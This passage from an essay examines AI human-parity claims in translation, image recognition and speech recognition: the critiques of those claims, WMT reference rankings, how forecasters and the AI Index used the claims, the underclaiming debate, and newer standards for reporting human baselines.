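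The workers also scored whole articles, a little over 100 for each version. The human translations again scored higher, 78.9 to 76.0, but this time the difference was not significant. Under Microsoft's definition, the system would have reached parity in this test after failing the previous one, simply because this test had fewer items. Graham and colleagues limited their conclusion to this system and this test set, and said that it did not show machine translation in general to be below human level.

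### A second human translation

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) tested how much the result depended on the translator, using another professional translation of the Chinese originals, commissioned from a vendor that edited it heavily for smooth English. Professional translators comparing whole articles still preferred it to the machine translation for fluency, by 61% to 18%. Its lead on adequacy, 50% to 41%, was not statistically significant.

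A bilingual member of the team then checked 150 sentences in all three versions without knowing where each came from. The table shows how many sentences had at least one error of each kind.

| Sentences with an error, out of 150 | Microsoft's human translation | Second human translation | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| Incorrect word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing content | 22 | 62 | 34 |
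| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |

The editing had made the second translation smoother but less faithful to the source, and that translation left something out almost twice as often as the machine did. So a machine could be as accurate as one professional translation and less accurate than another. Even the better professional translation had errors in more than half of its sentences. Only one person checked the translations, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the machine clearly had trouble with word choice and word order.

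### Microsoft's response

Microsoft does not seem to have published a rebuttal. It had released its translations and ratings so that others could check them, and Microsoft's lead author, Hany Hassan, commented on a draft of the critical paper by Toral and colleagues. Microsoft's *Neural Machine Translation Enabling Human Parity Innovations In the Cloud* (June 2019) still called the result a breakthrough.

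Christian Federmann, who co-wrote the 2018 paper and helped develop the software for collecting the ratings, later accepted the criticism in print. *Assessing Human-Parity in Machine Translation on the Segment Level* (Graham, Federmann and colleagues, 2020) describes conclusions of human parity as "still overly ambitious at that time".

### Machines above the human reference

The same paper reports that machines caught up soon afterwards. In the 2019 WMT contest, which used only original source texts, a system from Facebook tied with the human translator from English to Russian and beat the human translator in both directions between English and German. From English to Czech, however, a system that had outscored the human translation in 2018 lost to it in 2019, once judges could see whole documents.

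Some of the machine's bad failures did not show in the averages. Federmann and his co-authors collected at least 15 ratings for each of 540 sentences in each direction. From English to Russian, the machine scored below 50 and the human translator above 50 on 12 sentences, and there were none the other way round. One of the 12 mentioned "an unknown person on Capitol Hill", and the machine's Russian implied that the person was standing on a hill. In another, the machine translated "detained" as "delayed".

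Since then, WMT has had annotators mark and grade the individual errors in each translation. This gives something like an error count, though it still depends on human judgment. The annotators also grade the human reference translation, so it is ranked alongside the mach・translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected the human references' ranks for 2022 to 2024. Two English–German contests had two references each.

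| Contest | Place of the human reference | Reference segments with an error, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30 |
| 2022 English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 41 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86 |
| 2023 English–German | 1st of 13 | 59 |
| 2023 Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 87 |
| 2024 English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42 |
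| 2024 English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19 |
| 2024 Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32 |

In 2022 and 2023, a human reference came first in five of the six contests. The exception was in 2023 for Chinese to English, the direction of Microsoft's claim, where the reference came 12th. Annotators found errors in 87% of that reference, so its low rank probably reflects a poor translation as well as good machine translation. In 2024, no human reference came first. That year's Spanish result is better evidence of progress, because the reference had the fewest faulty segments of any in the table and still came 8th.

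A reference is also only one translation, and professional translations differ a great deal. In the 2020 study by Läubli and colleagues, professional raters compared the two human translations of the Chinese articles and found Microsoft's more adequate in 64% of judgments and the other in 27%. The 2024 rankings therefore show that the best machines beat the references WMT used, but not that they would beat a careful translator with plenty of time.

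According to Kim and colleagues, systems built on large language models can now match or exceed human translation on standard benchmarks, and researchers are calling for harder tests. The three translation directions of 2024 involve only English, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, which all have vast amounts of training text. Hassan and colleagues noted in 2018 that quality depends heavily on the supply of such text, so these results are weak evidence of how well systems translate languages with little of it.

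Wrong names in human reference translations are still a problem, because they can distort the scores that software gives machine translations. In the three contests that counted wrong names separately, they made up 3% to 15% of the errors in the human references. Kim and colleagues replaced correct names in references with wrong ones, then scored the same machine translations against both versions. Even the most robust scoring program gave the higher score with the wrong names 23% of the time. When the researchers ranked nine translation systems, wrong names in the reference reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs.

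## How forecasters use the three claims

Forecasters of AI progress need dated results to estimate how fast a field is moving. A human-parity claim gives them a date and also seems to show how a system's performance compares with people's. Timelines of AI progress have used all three benchmarks this way, and the level set for human performance has mattered more than the exact dates.

### How fast machines cross the human range

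Forecasters have used ImageNet to estimate how long machines take to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. If the time is short, people will have little warning between a system that does a job badly and one that does it better than experts. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) puts the time at three years.

To set the untrained level, five people, some from AI Impacts, tried the task using Karpathy's labelling interface. Their top-5 error ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. The network AlexNet beat that median in 2012, with an error of 15.3%. The trained level is Karpathy's own error of 5.1%. The system credited with passing it is a later, larger network by the same four Microsoft researchers, which had an error of 4.49% in December 2015. Using their February result would give the same year.

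Both human levels are rough estimates. AI Impacts noted that the five people were not a random sample and had no time limit. It added that nobody knows how well a highly talented and practised person would do, because hardly anyone classifies ImageNet pictures as a hobby. The table shows how the estimate changes with other choices.

| Untrained level | Trained level | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
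| Median of five people, passed in 2012 | Karpathy's 5.1%, passed in 2015 | 3 years |
| Best of the five (11%), passed in 2013 or 2014 | Karpathy's 5.1%, passed in 2015 | 1 or 2 years |
| Median of five people, passed in 2012 | Karpathy's guess for a group of experts (3%), passed in 2016 | 4 years |
| Median of five people, passed in 2012 | Best of five well-trained people, nearly matched in 2020 | 8 years |

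The last row, which uses the re-test by Shankar and colleagues, more than doubles the estimate. It does not correct the estimate, because it runs from a 2012 date based on top-5 error to a 2020 date based on multi-label accuracy. Shankar and colleagues tested no untrained people, so there is no starting date under their scoring rule. Under the original rule, the estimate stays between one and four years, whichever people are used to set the human levels. The estimate is therefore fairly stable for the contest as it was run, but much less certain for the skill of recognising objects.

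### The AI Index lists

The AI Index, a yearly report led from Stanford University, put the three benchmarks on one list. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) described the first version of the list as covering areas of "significant progress towards matching or exceeding human performance". A year later, the AI Index (2018) described the same list more strongly, as a timeline of cases where AI "reached or beat" human level.

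The 2018 list dates the ImageNet result to 2016, when the error rate fell below 3%, compared with "about 5%" for people. It dates the Switchboard result to 2017 and credits Microsoft and IBM with coming "within close range" of parity, which is a fair account of the evidence at the time. The new entry for Chinese-to-English translation credits Microsoft's system with "human-level quality and accuracy", without a similar hedge.

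Läubli, Sennrich and Volk disputed the translation result in 2018, as did a team led by Toral. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* nevertheless repeated the translation entry word for word. Its editors had reviewed the list, since they corrected the ImageNet task from "object detection" to "object classification".

Both editions warn readers not to over-interpret the list, because the results "say nothing about the ability of the systems to generalize to other tasks". The warning is sound, but it doesn't cover the dispute over translation, which was about whether the system had reached human level on the listed task. A forecaster who follows the warning could therefore still put a wrong date in a model.

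The AI Index also charted scores against human baselines. One chart tracked GLUE, a set of nine English language tasks released in May 2018, on which non-experts were thought to score about 90%. By that autumn, systems had closed roughly half the gap between the first published result and the human level. By 2023 the human baseline ranked 23rd on GLUE and 8th on SuperGLUE, its harder successor.

### From a benchmark score to a general capability

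Anyone who reads such a chart as a record of general capability assumes that the human baseline comes from capable people doing their best, that the test is as hard as the task, that the system would do as well on other data, and that the task represents the larger ability. Critics have challenged each assumption separately.

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the human baselines behind the SuperGLUE benchmark, where machines outscored people on six of ten tasks. One task consists of yes-or-no questions about a short passage. People had answered only 100 of these questions, about 3% of the test set, and got 89.0% right. The five best systems got between 90.5% and 92.4%. With only 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the human score runs from about 83% to 95%, which includes all five systems' scores.

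Pay varied as well. Crowd workers on one reading task got $3.60 an hour. On another, where the pay is unknown, people were wrong on 18.2% of true-or-false choices, and the best system scored 7.8 points higher than they did. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay led to careless work. That is plausible, but they did not test it by paying a new group more. They concede that their evidence shows only that nobody had properly established that the machines are better than people, not that people are still better.

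Weak human baselines explain much of the dispute over ImageNet and Switchboard, where better-prepared people later did better against the machines. They explain less of the dispute over translation, where the main problem was how Microsoft compared the human and machine translations.

A test can be easier than the task it represents, even when the baseline is good. In one common language test, systems judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. Declerck and colleagues recount that in 2018 Adam Poliak and others found that systems did surprisingly well on several such tests without seeing the first sentence. The crowd workers who wrote the examples had often produced contradictions by adding a negative word, so that word alone was enough to identify the answer. Another team found that a system's accuracy at answering questions from memory fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the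 question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. Microsoft's translation test had a milder version of this problem, because half its source text had been translated from English and the raters saw sentences one at a time.

Distribution shift is a separate worry from difficulty, because a hard test can still resemble the training data. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, quotes the linguist Tal Linzen, who wrote in 2020 that the behaviour of current deep learning systems on data unlike their training data is "unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans". The re-test of ImageNet partly supports Linzen, since the networks did worse on new photographs while people did about as well as before. But the networks still got about nine in ten of the new photographs right, so "unpredictable" is too strong a description of their behaviour.

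The last assumption is that a system that performs a task has general competence in the area. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people who make this assumption confuse performance with competence. The habit comes from dealing with other people. Someone who can transcribe a telephone call, for example, can almost certainly also follow a conversation at a noisy table. A machine can perform the task without having the broader competence, as has happened in speech recognition.

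Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, go further, arguing that no dataset can measure a general ability such as "visual understanding". ImageNet is one of their two main examples. Its categories come from a dictionary-like database other researchers built for another purpose, and its photographs tend to have the object in the middle. About 45% of the images in an early version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Microsoft made a fourth claim of the same kind, with a broader conclusion, in January 2021. Raji, Bender and colleagues note that the company announced that its language model DeBERTa had surpassed people on SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

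This argument applies less to speech recognition and translation than to image recognition. Raji and colleagues treat the first two as practical, well-defined tasks, for which it is enough to ask whether the benchmark resembles the real work. Their objection to ImageNet also leaves out a point that matters to forecasters, which is that a benchmark can be a poor measure of what one system can do and still be a good sign of where a field is heading. By their own account, the current wave of deep learning would have been impossible without ImageNet. A forecaster who concluded from the falling error rate of 2012 to 2015 that neural networks would soon become much more useful would have been right, even if they misunderstood what the networks could recognize.

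Neither Raji and colleagues nor Declerck and colleagues discuss all three claims together. Raji and colleagues use only ImageNet, and Declerck and colleagues mention translation in a footnote.

### The case against discounting

Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, worries about the opposite mistake, describing AI systems as less capable than they are, which he calls underclaiming. Of the three claims he mentions only the one about translation, which he says "severely overstates what has been accomplished", but he thinks corrections to such claims tend to go too far.

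One reason is the delay between a model's release and its analysis. Bowman took ten papers at random from those analysing language models at a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and half covered only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median delay was nearly three years, though a similar check of a conference later that year found a median of two. Models improved a lot in that time. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the later model DeBERTa got 96%.

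Linzen's statement, one of Bowman's examples, cites a 2017 experiment in which an algorithm altered reading passages in ways that fooled machines but not people. The best system dropped from 81 to 39 points on the harder set of altered passages. A 2018 system dropped from 87 to 64, and a 2019 system from 89 to 69. The weakness remained in 2019, but the drop had shrunk from 42 points to 20, so the 2017 figure was a bad guide to "current" systems in 2020.

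Some tests also guarantee low scores. If researchers keep only the questions that a model gets wrong, that model will score zero however good it is, and similar models will do badly too. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of graduate-level questions, rejected any question that leading models could answer, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's stronger o1 scored 8%. Those scores show that the filter worked, but they are close to useless as an estimate of how much the models knew.

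Bowman thinks underclaiming does practical harm. A company that sees its system working will stop listening to researchers who insist it cannot work, even when they warn about real dangers. And people who believe AI has made little progress will not prepare for what comes next. He proposes that anyone reporting a failure state which model failed, whether better ones exist, and whether the test was designed to trick the model.

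The re-tests of Microsoft's claims hold up well by this rule. Läubli and colleagues judged the translations that Microsoft had released a few months earlier. IBM measured human transcribers within five months of the speech claim, and compared them with its own newer system as well as Microsoft's. Shankar and colleagues included the best networks of 2020 and used new photographs that nobody had picked to trick machines. None of these studies was underclaiming when it appeared, though it would be underclaiming to cite the 2018 translation study today as evidence of what machines cannot translate.

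### What happened after each claim

If disputed claims are usually a few years early, a forecaster who discards them will underestimate the pace of progress. The later results allow a rough check of that premise.

| Claim | Later evidence on the same or a similar test | Years after the claim |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, February 2015 | Networks close to the best of five well-trained people in 2020, and ahead of that person overall in 2022 | 5 to 7 |
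| Switchboard, October 2016 | Error rate equal to that of IBM's best transcriber in 2017, and well below two commercial services on corrected transcripts in 2022 | 1 to 6 |
| Chinese to English, March 2018 | Human reference in 12th place of 16 in 2023, though the reference was a poor one | 5 |

The claims came true on these benchmarks within about seven years, so anyone who dismissed them as hype would have been wrong about these tests fairly soon. Systems may have reached parity earlier than the dates suggest, because each date marks when someone measured the result. Translation between English and German had already reached parity in 2019.

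Some people dismissed the claims. When the first AI Index came out, MIT Technology Review's *Progress in AI isn't as Impressive as You Might Think* (2017) presented it as evidence against the idea that machines were approaching human-type intelligence. Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence still isn't a game changer* went further, saying that researchers were "not much closer than they were decades ago" to replicating such intelligence. The column was right that systems of the time often failed when the task changed slightly, but it was a poor guide to the following decade. By 2026 a single general-purpose model could name the objects in a photograph and discuss them, and systems built on such models were matching human translations on standard benchmarks.

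The claims have proved less reliable when read as evidence of general capability. Years after the speech claim, recognisers still did much worse on Black speakers than on white ones and struggled when people in meetings talked over each other, yet they had overtaken ordinary listeners on short English recordings in noise. Machines did not reach human level at "speech recognition" in any single year, so a timeline with one entry for it will be too early for some uses and too late for others.

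Three cases are too few to support a rule such as adding five years to any parity claim, and they all come from fields where progress continued. In a field that stalled, a premature claim could stay false for decades. A five-year error matters little in a prediction about 2060, but in the AI Impacts estimate it is the difference between three years and eight.

### How researchers report human comparisons now

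Some of the criticism has become written rules, such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology. A developer that compares a model with people should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them and what resources they could use, as well as any differences between the human test and the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference. Under such a rule, a report of the 5.1% human error rate on ImageNet should have stated that it came from one person.

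*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the standard with three developers' reports from that spring. All three reports gave several of the recommended details, but many details were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from every report. The developers wrote these reports before the standard came out, so the comparison provides a baseline but cannot show whether the standard has helped.

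Newer benchmarks differ in how they measure human performance. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, recruited 36 people, split equally among high-school students, doctoral students and IT engineers, and reported an average for each group. This is better than a single "human" line because it shows which groups a model outperforms. But good human baselines take a lot of people's time, and longer tests take more. Each person answered only 153 of the 14,381 questions, about 1%, and that took up to five hours.

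*MBABench-2.0* (2026), which has AI agents construct financial spreadsheets, deliberately omits a human baseline. It argues that a human pass rate would depend on how experienced the people were, how long they had, and whether anyone reviewed their work before grading. Karpathy made much the same point about ImageNet in 2015. A spreadsheet passes if its results are correct and it largely follows the conventions of the profession, regardless of how many people could do the same. This standard is probably more useful than a human baseline for someone deciding whether to use an agent. It doesn't give forecasters a date when machines overtook people, but the benchmark includes estimates of how long a person would need for each task, so forecasters can still track whether agents are passing longer tasks.
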